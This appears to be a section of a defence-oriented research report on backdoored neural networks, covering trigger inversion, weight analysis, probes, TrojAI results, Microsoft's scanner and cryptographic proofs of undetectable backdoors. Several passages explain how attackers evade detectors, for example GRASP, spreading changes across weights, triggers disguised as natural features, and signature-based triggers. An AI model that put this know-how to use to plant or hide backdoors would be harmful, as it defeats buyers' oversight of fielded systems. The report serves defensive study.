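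### Reasons for doubt

The RAND team concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies. One reason is that an enemy often has simpler options. In one test, software that identifies speakers by voice was right 82 percent of the time on unaltered recordings. A sophisticated adversarial attack reduced this to 70 percent. Adding static reduced it to 56 percent and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 percent, and neither of these methods required any knowledge of the model.

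An enemy can also weigh a backdoor against methods that work regardless of who trained the model. A camouflage net hides a tank from both human analysts and software, and jamming can affect a sensor whatever model processes its data. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), an intruder who already has access to a system will often find an ordinary cyberattack on its AI components more practical than a mathematical attack on the model.

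A second kind of sensor makes the attacker's job harder. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed pattern would not fool radar or a system that detects radio signals. They recommend combining several kinds of sensor, but warn that a simple majority vote among the sensors can fail if two are wrong at once.

Some of RAND's objections apply less to backdoors, because the attacker chooses the trigger. That may be why Ma and colleagues' T-shirt did much better than the adversarial patches they compared it with. The patches succeeded 17 to 64 percent of the time, though they were tested on different videos.

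But a backdoor carries risks that a camouflage net does not. The attacker must reach the model or its data long before the war. The contractor may then switch to a new base model, or fine-tune the old one until the backdoor fades. The attacker will probably not hear about the change, and he cannot check without showing the trigger to the system he hopes to surprise. To succeed, he must get access, the backdoor must survive every update and go unfound, and the trigger must work on the day. If each of these four steps has an even chance, his overall chance is about 6 percent. These numbers are invented, but a sensible general would not stake an offensive on a plan with so many steps.

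### What a prepared failure is worth

An unreliable plan may still be worth trying if it costs little. Dabholkar and colleagues' AI agents could put a backdoor into a model for less than $30 once they had the weights, so most of the expense is in gaining access. If each attempt had a 6 percent chance of success, a state that made 20 independent attempts on different suppliers would have about a 70 percent chance of getting at least one usable backdoor. Each attempt would also risk discovery, which might matter more to a government that is not yet at war.

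A backdoor can make every copy of a model fail at once, whereas camouflage protects only the vehicles it covers. The failure can also come without warning, because a detector that misses a column of tanks shows the same empty road as one with nothing to detect. Jamming, by contrast, alerts the other side that something is wrong. An attacker with a backdoor can still use camouflage and jammers.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversarial attack works only once if the victim discovers it, because developers can easily train a model against a known example. They concede that attacks that hide things are hard to discover. In their account, how long it takes to notice one depends on luck and spot checks, developing a countermeasure then takes days to weeks, and retraining personnel takes weeks more. An attack that works only once is of little use for harassment over a long war, but it may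 be enough for the first night of a surprise attack.

A military buyer can make a backdoor less useful to an enemy without finding it. If operators compare the camera's detections with those from radar, they will notice the failure within minutes when one screen shows an empty road and the other shows a column of vehicles. This protection is strongest when different suppliers trained the two models from different base models, because a saboteur would then have to tamper with both and find a trigger that both sensors can detect.

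## Searching a finished model for a hidden trigger

A buyer who cannot guess the trigger can use two main methods to search the model for signs of one. In trigger inversion, a program runs the model many times and works backwards to an input pattern that would change its answers. In weight analysis, a program looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Normally, both methods need a copy of the weights, so a buyer who can only send inputs to a sealed system cannot use them. They also miss any backdoor that a compiler or chip adds later.

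Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from IARPA's TrojAI program.

### How TrojAI scored detectors

The program's test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and grouped them into 27 data sets that covered images, text, malware, simulated agents and other tasks. The smallest models had a few layers, and the largest had 9 billion weights. For each data set, the team published some of the models and identified which had backdoors, so that researchers could develop detectors. NIST kept the rest sealed.

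Reese and colleagues explain that researchers could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score on the sealed test models. Researchers could therefore keep adjusting a detector until its score rose, without making it better at finding backdoors in general. To check for this, the test team held back another set of models in most rounds.

A detector gives each model a score, and a higher score means a backdoor is more likely. TrojAI's main measure of success was ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an ROC-AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

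The program had first used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. Teams responded by making their probabilities less extreme, which improved their results without helping them tell sound models from backdoored ones. ROC-AUC avoids this problem, but it does not show how many false alarms a buyer would have to accept. If the scores of sound and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.95 catches about 75 percent of backdoors when the buyer tolerates false alarms on 5 percent of sound models, and half when the buyer tolerates only 1 percent.

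### Trigger inversion

The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It treats a trigger as a shortcut to one class. A class is suspicious if a small change makes the model assign every picture to it, while every other class needs a large change. In the toy model described earlier, which counts fatigues as +4 and the patch as −8, a tester can get a soldier classified as a civilian by adding a patch to the sleeve. Without the backdoor, he would have to paint over the whole uniform.

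The tester needs the weights and some clean pictures. For each class t, a program searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original picture x. The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

and the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

average over all x of L(f(x′), t) + λ·‖m‖₁

Here f is the model, and L is a penalty that grows as the model's probability for class t falls. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes a large mask. The search uses the same calculus as training, but it changes the picture and keeps the weights fixed. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a version that takes up to 300 steps per class and stops early if the model's average confidence in that class reaches 99 percent.

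The program now has one mask size for each class and checks whether the smallest is abnormally small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the test. Let s be the smallest size, M the median size, and MAD the median distance of the sizes from M. Then

anomaly index = |s − M| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

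Suppose a model sorts vehicles into ten types, and the mask for "truck" covers 18 pixels, while the others cover 62, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 88, 92 and 100. The median is 79 and the median distance from it is 9, so the index for "truck" is 61 divided by 13.3 (9 times 1.48), or 4.6. The next smallest mask would have an index of only 1.3. The tester would suspect that someone trained the model to call other vehicles trucks, and would also have a rough picture of the trigger.

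*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) interprets an index above 2 as 95 percent confidence that the model has a backdoor, which is too high. On a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the ten mask sizes varied independently, a model without a backdoor would have about a 20 percent chance of at least one mask that small.

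The outlier test also fails completely on a model with only two classes, such as the soldier and civilian classifier. The median of two mask sizes is the midpoint between them, so both are equally far from it and the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. A tester would instead have to compare the masks with those from sound models of the same kind.

Even with many classes, the search can go wrong. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody poisoned. In one case, the pattern it reconstructed for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was designed to find. In *BadEncoder*, Jia and colleagues found an index below 2 for every classifier that had inherited a backdoor from an encoder. Neural Cleanse needs a model that sorts inputs into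 classes, so a buyer cannot run it directly on the encoder.

Neural Cleanse also assumes a compact trigger that works on every picture. The TrojAI test team built triggers that worked only on one class of object, only in one position or only in one colour, as well as colour filters that covered the whole picture. If a trigger affects only one class, the tester has to search every ordered pair of classes, which means 90 pairs for ten classes. For object detectors, the search must also cover every box the model might draw. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one detector, while the TrojAI limit was ten minutes.

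A method called K-Arm saves time by working on one class at a time and prioritising those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. This cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two earlier scanners. In one model, the attacker's class had a larger mask than many others until the fifth round of the search, so a program that dropped classes with large masks after the first round would have missed the backdoor.

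Text is harder to search because a program cannot change a word by a small amount. One TrojAI method, PICCOLO, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities gradually. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words. On 3,839 text models, with several kinds of attack, it reached an ROC-AUC of around 0.9. Another method, TIJO, searches models that take both pictures and text for backdoors that need a trigger in each. Searching for both triggers together raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

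An attacker can also train a model to resist the search. Some of the TrojAI researchers built an attack called GRASP that changes how the model's output varies near triggered inputs, so that small steps no longer lead to the trigger. GRASP defeated inversion methods of this kind without weakening the backdoor. Cryptographic proofs also show that some backdoors can't be found by any practical search.

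### Weight analysis

A weight-analysis program reduces each layer of a model to a set of statistics. These include the smallest, largest and average weights, how widely the weights vary, and the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The program feeds these statistics to an ordinary classifier trained on models known to be sound or backdoored.

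One of the simplest methods examines only the weights in the last layer, which has one row for each class. If a trigger must turn any picture into "truck", the "truck" row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, and it tends to accumulate large positive weights. The method adds up the weights in each row and tests whether one total is an outlier. It suits triggers that work on every picture. An outlier suggests that the model has a backdoor but does not reveal the trigger.

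Most other methods need reference models, because there is no general standard for what normal weights look like. An analyst cannot tell whether a weight of 0.3 is suspicious without knowing what clean models of the same design have in the same place. These methods train a detector on clean and backdoored models that resemble the suspect one. The buyer of a custom targeting model would usually have to train those models, including the backdoored ones, and the detector might miss an attacker's backdoor that differed from the buyer's.

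A trustworthy copy of the base model also helps. The analyst subtracts its weights from those of the suspect model, leaving only what changed during fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues found that this made backdoors significantly easier to detect, as long as all the models came from the same source. Subtraction doesn't help if the base model already contained the backdoor, because it subtracts the backdoor as well.

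Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, does not change a model's answers. Two models can therefore do the same job with quite different weights in the same positions. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them can help. It raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a traffic-sign model. Sorting lowered the ROC-AUC when the models shared a common ancestor and their neurons already lined up, in one case from 1.0 to 0.80.

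A backdoor is also harder to detect in a larger model, because the attacker can spread the change over more weights. Suppose the backdoor has to shift the model's score by 8, each altered weight contributes directly to that shift, and the same weight typically differs by 0.05 between two sound models. If the attacker alters ten weights, each changes by 0.8, or 16 times the ordinary variation, but if he alters 10,000, each changes by only 0.0008, far too little to notice. A detector could still find the backdoor by adding up the right 10,000 weights, but it would need many reference models to learn which ones they were.

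Reese and colleagues found that, for a fixed data set and type of trigger, detection became less accurate as models got larger. They caution that the models also differed in architecture, and some architectures show backdoors more clearly than others. The difficulty of the task matters too, because a large network with a simple task has more spare capacity to hide a backdoor in.

Weight analysis takes much less compute than trigger inversion once the reference models exist. In one malware round, a program based on weight statistics checked all the models in about ten minutes. For object detectors, the same approach took about 34 hours in total because it had to compute many more statistics.

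### Linear probes

Weights stay the same whatever the input, but a model also computes intermediate numbers, called activations, that change with each input. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads them:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of multipliers and b is a constant. Researchers record activations on two contrasting sets of inputs and choose w and b so that the score separates the two sets.

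Matsuoka cites an experiment on sleeper agents, language models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Probes detected when a model was about to misbehave, with an ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when they were trained on general pairs of contrasting prompts that revealed nothing about the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when triggered. Certain internal features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, though these features did not necessarily control the switch.

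These results are of limited use for acceptance testing, because a probe can react only when the trigger is in the input, and an acceptance test will probably never include it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to methods that need prompts that set off the backdoor. A probe is better suited to monitoring a model in the field, where it might raise an alarm when the enemy first uses the trigger. Matsuoka adds that an attacker who knows about a probe may be able to train the model to evade it.

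Activations become more informative if the buyer has the poisoned training data. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and two universities, tested this in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*. They used a small network that detects cyberattacks and has about 10,500 weights. They calculated how much each of its 121 inputs contributed to each answer, then grouped records with similar contributions and looked for a group in which one input had an abnormally strong influence. The trigger was in a routine field of network packets, and the method worked when 1 percent of the records contained it. An expert still had to decide whether a suspicious pattern was sabotage or a harmless quirk of the data.

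### Results across different kinds of model

The table gives ROC-AUC scores from several TrojAI rounds. The linear method feeds the weights themselves, instead of summary statistics, into a simple classifier. The last column shows the best score from any other detector in the comparison.

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear weight analysis | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
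| 11: image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13: object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: simulated agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16: simulated agents, varied settings | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18: malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

Most of these scores are high, but a good result in one round did not guarantee another in the next, even on the same kind of task. Linear weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.52, about chance, between the two object-detection rounds. Weight statistics scored 0.99 in two malware rounds and 0.72 in the third. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked on images often failed on text, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new domain.

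One detector for simulated agents transferred better. It was tested in a game where an agent had to cross a room without stepping into lava. Seeing lava ahead counted against moving forward for a sound agent, but not for a backdoored one. The detector looked for this difference and scored 0.99 in the original game and 0.98 in a new version without adjustment. The two games were closely related, so this is limited evidence that the detector would transfer to a military system.

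Overfitting explains part of the difficulty. The image-classification round in the table supplied 288 models for training detectors, and the linear method kept 1,000 weights from each. A linear formula with more adjustable numbers than examples can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so a detector can score perfectly on the published models by memorising them. Some later rounds supplied only one clean and one backdoored model for training, which is closer to what a buyer might have.

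Reese and colleagues report that, as models grew, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition. In language models, the early test backdoors were too easy to find. The test team had trained models to respond to fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". When a researcher typed "mercury", the model completed the phrase, because it had appeared so often in the training that planted the backdoor. One team scored 1.0 with a detector that looked for text the model had memorised unusually well.

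Reese and colleagues also tested backdoors with low attack success rates. Four language-model detectors that had scored perfectly fell, in the worst case, to about chance. The test used 12 models. If half had backdoors, random guessing would often score anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, so the test could not distinguish a useless detector from a mediocre one. Still, the fall from a perfect score is a reason for caution, since an attacker may accept a backdoor that works only some of the time.

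### Natural trojans and false alarms

Trigger inversion finds patterns that change a model's answers, whether or not anyone planted them. If a model has learned to recognise airplanes mainly by their wings, the smallest change that makes it label other pictures as airplanes may be adding a pair of wings. Such unplanted patterns, called natural trojans, caused many false alarms in TrojAI, particularly in an early image round whose models had no special training against adversarial examples.

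A TrojAI method called Ex-Ray tries to filter out such cases. If two people differ only in their noses, swapping the noses in their photographs would make a face-recognition model mistake each person for the other. Ex-Ray does something similar inside a model by finding the smallest set of internal features that must be swapped to turn one class into another. If the features a suspected trigger uses largely match these ordinary differences between the two classes, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural. Adding this filter improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent and that of another scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

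An attacker who wants the model to classify soldiers as civilians can choose a trigger that resembles civilian clothing, such as a particular striped scarf. Ex-Ray's filter may then discard the trigger as a natural difference between the classes.

A natural trojan is a real flaw in the model even though no one planted it, so the buyer should still ask for a repair. The buyer can do this without accusing the contractor of dishonesty.

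### Recovering triggers from language models

Neural Cleanse can check each class an image classifier might output, but a language model can produce any text, so there is no short list of wrong answers to check. The search is hard even with full access to the weights. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle that gave contestants all 671 billion weights of each of three backdoored models. One contestant, zxsimon, reports in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* that trying large numbers of varied prompts did not work well.

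In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that exploits the same weakness as the TrojAI detector for memorised text. The scanner gives the model only the standard marker that comes before a user's message and lets it continue. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often wrote out the poisoned examples from their training, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings and collects the strings that recur most often.

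The scanner then tests pieces of those strings as possible triggers by looking for three signs. A real trigger makes the model's output differ sharply from its normal answer. It usually makes the output more predictable, because the model is producing the attacker's chosen response. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. The tokens in a trigger strongly influence one another but have little effect on the rest of the prompt. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether adding any of them to ordinary prompts changes the answers.

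Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed response to the trigger and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure computer code. It raised no false alarms on 13 models without backdoors. On 12 models with 8 billion weights, it caught 83 percent of the backdoors, compared with 77 percent for BAIT and 42 percent for ICLScan, two earlier scanners.

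The scanner often succeeded without finding the whole trigger, because many of the backdoors responded to fragments of it. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. This helps testers, although an attacker could train a model further to ignore partial triggers.

To use the scanner, a buyer needs the model files and the ability to run the model and observe its attention patterns. The buyer does not need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim, train anything, or have the original data. Microsoft says the scanner cannot check a model that is available only through an online service, and that it may miss triggers that developers insert as a hidden mark of ownership. The researchers have not tested it on models that also accept images.

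The test backdoors were also unusually favourable to a method based on memorisation. Half of the examples used to plant them contained the trigger, which was always the same string. Poisoned examples may be much harder to extract from a model if they are a tiny fraction of its training data, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The final step also needs a way to measure bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. To detect a planning assistant that recommends slightly worse supply routes, testers would have to anticipate that behaviour and design a separate measure for it.

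A trigger based on meaning is a further problem because it has no fixed string for the model to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about one of the books that would not have activated it. They did not run Microsoft's complete scanner, but the result suggests that its first step would produce little useful text.

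In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers when they already knew what the bad behaviour was. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce it, then tried to interpret those changes. The method worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What an alarm is worth

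A buyer who gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the model is sabotaged. The answer depends on how common sabotage is, as well as on the detector. If a share π of models is sabotaged, the detector catches a share d of them, and it raises false alarms on a share f of sound models, then the share of alarms that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of backdoors and raises false alarms on 5 percent of sound models. If its scores follow the bell curves described earlier, its ROC-AUC would be about 0.98, close to the best TrojAI results. The table shows the results if a buyer applies the detector to 10,000 models.

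| | One model in 1,000 sabotaged | One model in ten sabotaged |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged models | 10 | 1,000 |
| Correct alarms | 9 | 900 |
| False alarms | about 500 | 450 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | about 2% | about 67% |
| Share of passed models that are sabotaged | about 0.01% | about 1.2% |

If sabotage is rare, the buyer should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, since rejecting every flagged model would discard about 55 sound ones for each sabotaged one. If intelligence suggests someone has compromised a particular supplier, the same alarm is much stronger evidence. About half the models in the TrojAI collection had backdoors, which matches neither case.

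If one model in 1,000 is sabotaged, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent for half of the alarms to be correct. To show a rate that low by the zero-failure bound, a tester would need to scan more than 3,000 sound models without a single alarm. Microsoft's test used 13 sound models, and its result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 21 percent.

Running a second detector on the flagged models helps if the two make different mistakes. If two detectors of this quality were independent, about 24 percent of the models flagged by both would have backdoors in the one-in-1,000 case, up from 2 percent with one detector, but the pair would catch only 81 percent of backdoors. In practice, both detectors may make the same mistake on a natural trojan.

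Some TrojAI researchers suggest screening models with weight analysis and then using trigger inversion on those that look suspicious. Weight analysis is quick but produces only a score, which a contractor can dispute. Trigger inversion can produce a pattern that the buyer can print and photograph next to vehicles that were not in the model's training data, to check whether the model's answers change.

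## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors will escape every practical detector, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. If they are, even detectors better than TrojAI's, which missed some backdoors, will not catch them all. One of the paper's constructions can hide a backdoor in any model, but only from testers who cannot look inside it. Another hides a backdoor even from testers who have all the weights, but works only on a simple kind of network.

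### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly tells paying applicants which insignificant digits to change in their applications to get approved. For this to work, ordinary applications must practically never contain the right digits, and the bank must be unable to work them out from the model.

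A digital signature is a string of bits that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message.

The attacker divides each input into the main content w, one bit y for the answer he wants, and a space σ for a signature. If h is the clean model, the backdoored model h̃ gives

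h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer encoded by y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

The model contains only the public key, and the attacker keeps the secret key. In a digital photograph, the attacker could put y and σ in the lowest-order bits of some pixels, where a change is too faint for a person to see.

h̃ and h disagree only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who finds such an input must have produced a valid signature without the secret key. Any practical way of finding these inputs, however clever, would therefore also be a practical way of forging signatures. Guessing is hopeless too. In a simpler version of the construction, with a 2,048-bit check, a given input passes with probability 2^−2048, or about one in 10^616.

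The theorem requires a secure signature scheme and an input long enough to hold a signature. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let A be any program that examines a model and answers "backdoored" or "clean", and whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the security parameter (roughly, the length of the signature). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such program,

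|P(A answers "backdoored" for a backdoored model) − P(A answers "backdoored" for a clean model)| ≤ negl(n)

where negl(n) eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction. Such a detector would raise false alarms almost exactly as often as it caught backdoors, so its ROC-AUC would be practically 0.5. Black-box undetectability means that this holds when A can only submit inputs and read the answers. White-box undetectability means that it holds even when A receives the architecture and all the weights.

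The signature backdoor is undetectable only in the black-box sense. In their MIT lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML Models*, Choi and Wu (2026) point out that a tester with the weights could find the part of the network that checks signatures. Even then, the tester could not produce an input that activates the backdoor. The backdoor is also non-replicable, so someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one. A uniform patch lacks this property, because anyone who captures one can copy it.

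Fine-tuning may also leave the backdoor intact. Ordinary data never contain a valid signature, so changing the weights that check for one would not improve the model's performance on those data.

### Hiding from a tester who has the weights

The second theorem concerns random Fourier features, a method that turns an input x into a long list of features of the form

φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

Each feature has its own list of random numbers g, drawn from a bell curve, and its own random shift b. Training leaves these fixed and sets only the weights that combine the features into an answer.

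The attacker chooses a secret pattern s and draws each g from a slightly different distribution, so that g·s is always very close to a whole number k plus a half. Adding s to the input then moves each wave by k and a half cycles:

φ(x + s) ≈ cos(2π(g·x + b) + 2π(k + ½)) = −φ(x)

Every feature changes sign, so the combined score does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. He can use the customer's own data, follow the agreed training program exactly and even hand over the random numbers afterwards. To detect the tampering, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The theorem assumes that at least one of two such lattice problems is too hard even for a quantum computer. It also assumes that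 the input is not a borderline case for the model.

The theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights never change. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of one-layer network, based on a different hard problem. Engineers normally train every layer, and it is an open question whether either backdoor would survive that training.

The secret key may also give its holder little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that outperform those the key provides.

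### Larger networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks, provided honest suppliers also obfuscate their models. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. An honest contractor might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

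The method converts the network into a circuit of logical operations, adds a hidden check, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The check runs part of the input through a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short string into a longer one that looks random, and compares the result with a stored number. In the backdoored model, the attacker computes that number from a secret string, so an input containing the string passes. If the number were truly random, almost certainly no input would pass, and the network would behave exactly like one with no check.

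No efficient program can tell the two kinds of stored number apart. The obfuscation also guarantees that no efficient program can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equal-sized circuits that always give the same answers. Together, these facts make the backdoored network indistinguishable from an honest one. A signature check also makes the backdoor non-replicable.

Text has no low-order bits to adjust, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, which conceals one message inside another, to hide the trigger in an ordinary-looking prompt. This requires a suitable steganographic function. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical.

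Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor does not rely on obfuscation, and even a tester with unlimited computing power cannot reliably detect it. The result requires that the first layer be a fixed set of random numbers that compresses n inputs into m outputs, that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. Under these conditions, the best possible tester beats guessing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and 100 outputs, that is about 1 percent.

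This backdoor lets an attacker alter any input by an amount that should noticeably change the model's output, while keeping the output almost the same. That might help someone deceive software that compares two images, but it would not make a targeting model misclassify a soldier as a civilian.

| Construction | What the tester may see | Models covered | Main assumption | Can others copy the trigger? |
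|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Answers only | Any, if the input has room | One-way functions exist | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Everything | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Lattice problems are hard | Yes |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Everything | Obfuscated networks | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist | No |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Everything | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Lattice problems are hard (only to stop others finding the trigger) | Yes |

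Other researchers have studied models closer to those that engineers use. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the signature backdoor to image classification. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) tries to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern networks. Bogdanov and colleagues describe two 2026 constructions for practical image classifiers. One comes with a proof that efficient testers cannot detect it, and the other with experimental evidence that it resists several defences.

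### When a defender can win

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task than judging a model in isolation. The defender sees a particular input and has to decide whether it is the trigger. A monitor in a fielded weapon would face the same task.

They define the task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a clean model, and a trigger is picked at random from the ordinary inputs. The attacker then builds a backdoored model that differs from the clean model on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and must decide which pair it was given.

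The defender can train new models on ordinary inputs, using the suspect model's answers as labels, and raise an alarm if a majority of them disagrees with the suspect model on the input in question. Each new model learns from about 1/(5ε) examples, few enough that they will probably include none of the inputs whose answers the attacker changed. If m is the number of examples and d is the VC dimension, the measure of flexibility introduced earlier, the defender's probability of error is at most about 3d/m. For ε of one in a million and d of 100, m is 200,000 and the bound is 0.15 percent. Rarer triggers, which are harder to find by random acceptance testing, make this defence easier.

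With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is far smaller than 1/d. This is little help with a large network. If d were 100 million, the same 0.15 percent bound would take 200 billion examples for each vote. Christiano and colleagues also proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of models that a program can learn efficiently from examples. For logical circuits in general, they proved that no efficient defence exists, assuming that one-way functions and secure obfuscation exist.

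Defence can be much easier than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and it takes unusually many questions to single out one rare input. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree is not too large, the defender can flag any input that needs too many questions.

All of these defences depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker chooses it, as an enemy would when picking a patch for its own troops, the defender may have no way to tell which of two models is the original, since each could be an altered copy of the other.

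A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without first determining whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser and three co-authors, 2024) studies this approach. According to Christiano and colleagues, the paper's defender only queries the suspect model, and can efficiently recover accurate answers if the function to be learned is close to linear or polynomial. If a few wave-like components dominate the function, the defender can build a whole clean model. A classifier that recognises vehicles in photographs is unlikely to meet either condition.

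The 2022 paper also proves that a defender can remove a backdoor's effect under certain conditions. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's outputs, so that a small change to the input has little effect on the result. The averaged answers are guaranteed to be accurate only if the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. The defender also has to know roughly how much a trigger can alter the input, and an attacker who learns the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

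*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) has the most useful result for a buyer worried about poisoned data. It proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot create a backdoor with this kind of cryptographic protection. For the backdoor to work, ordinary training has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule.

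Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, but did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The theorem assumes that the defender has the weights and a representative set of inputs labeled as triggered or not. A buyer at an acceptance test has no triggered inputs, and the theorem does not help the buyer find a first one. It would help after an attack, once investigators had recorded enough triggered inputs. The theorem does not cover attackers who edit the weights or tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret key.

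### Cryptographic triggers in a weapon's classifier

All of these proofs concern exact digital inputs, but a camera does not reproduce an exact string of bits. If a signature has 2,048 bits and each has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving the camera and image compression, the whole signature survives about 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent per bit, it survives about once in a billion attempts.

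Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a receiver can repair mistakes, would make the trigger less fragile. An attacker might then print the signature as a grid of black and white squares. But 2,048 bits need at least 45 by 46 squares, and the sensor has to resolve each one. The signature also has to match the rest of the picture, which the attacker cannot predict pixel by pixel. The attacker could sign a fixed message instead, but anyone who photographed the grid could copy it.

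The random-feature backdoor has a similar weakness. If the secret pattern changes 100 input values, it typically shifts each wave by about 20 cycles. If a camera recorded the pattern 5 percent too faint, the shift would typically be about one cycle too small. The error would differ from wave to wave, so the waves would no longer all change sign together.

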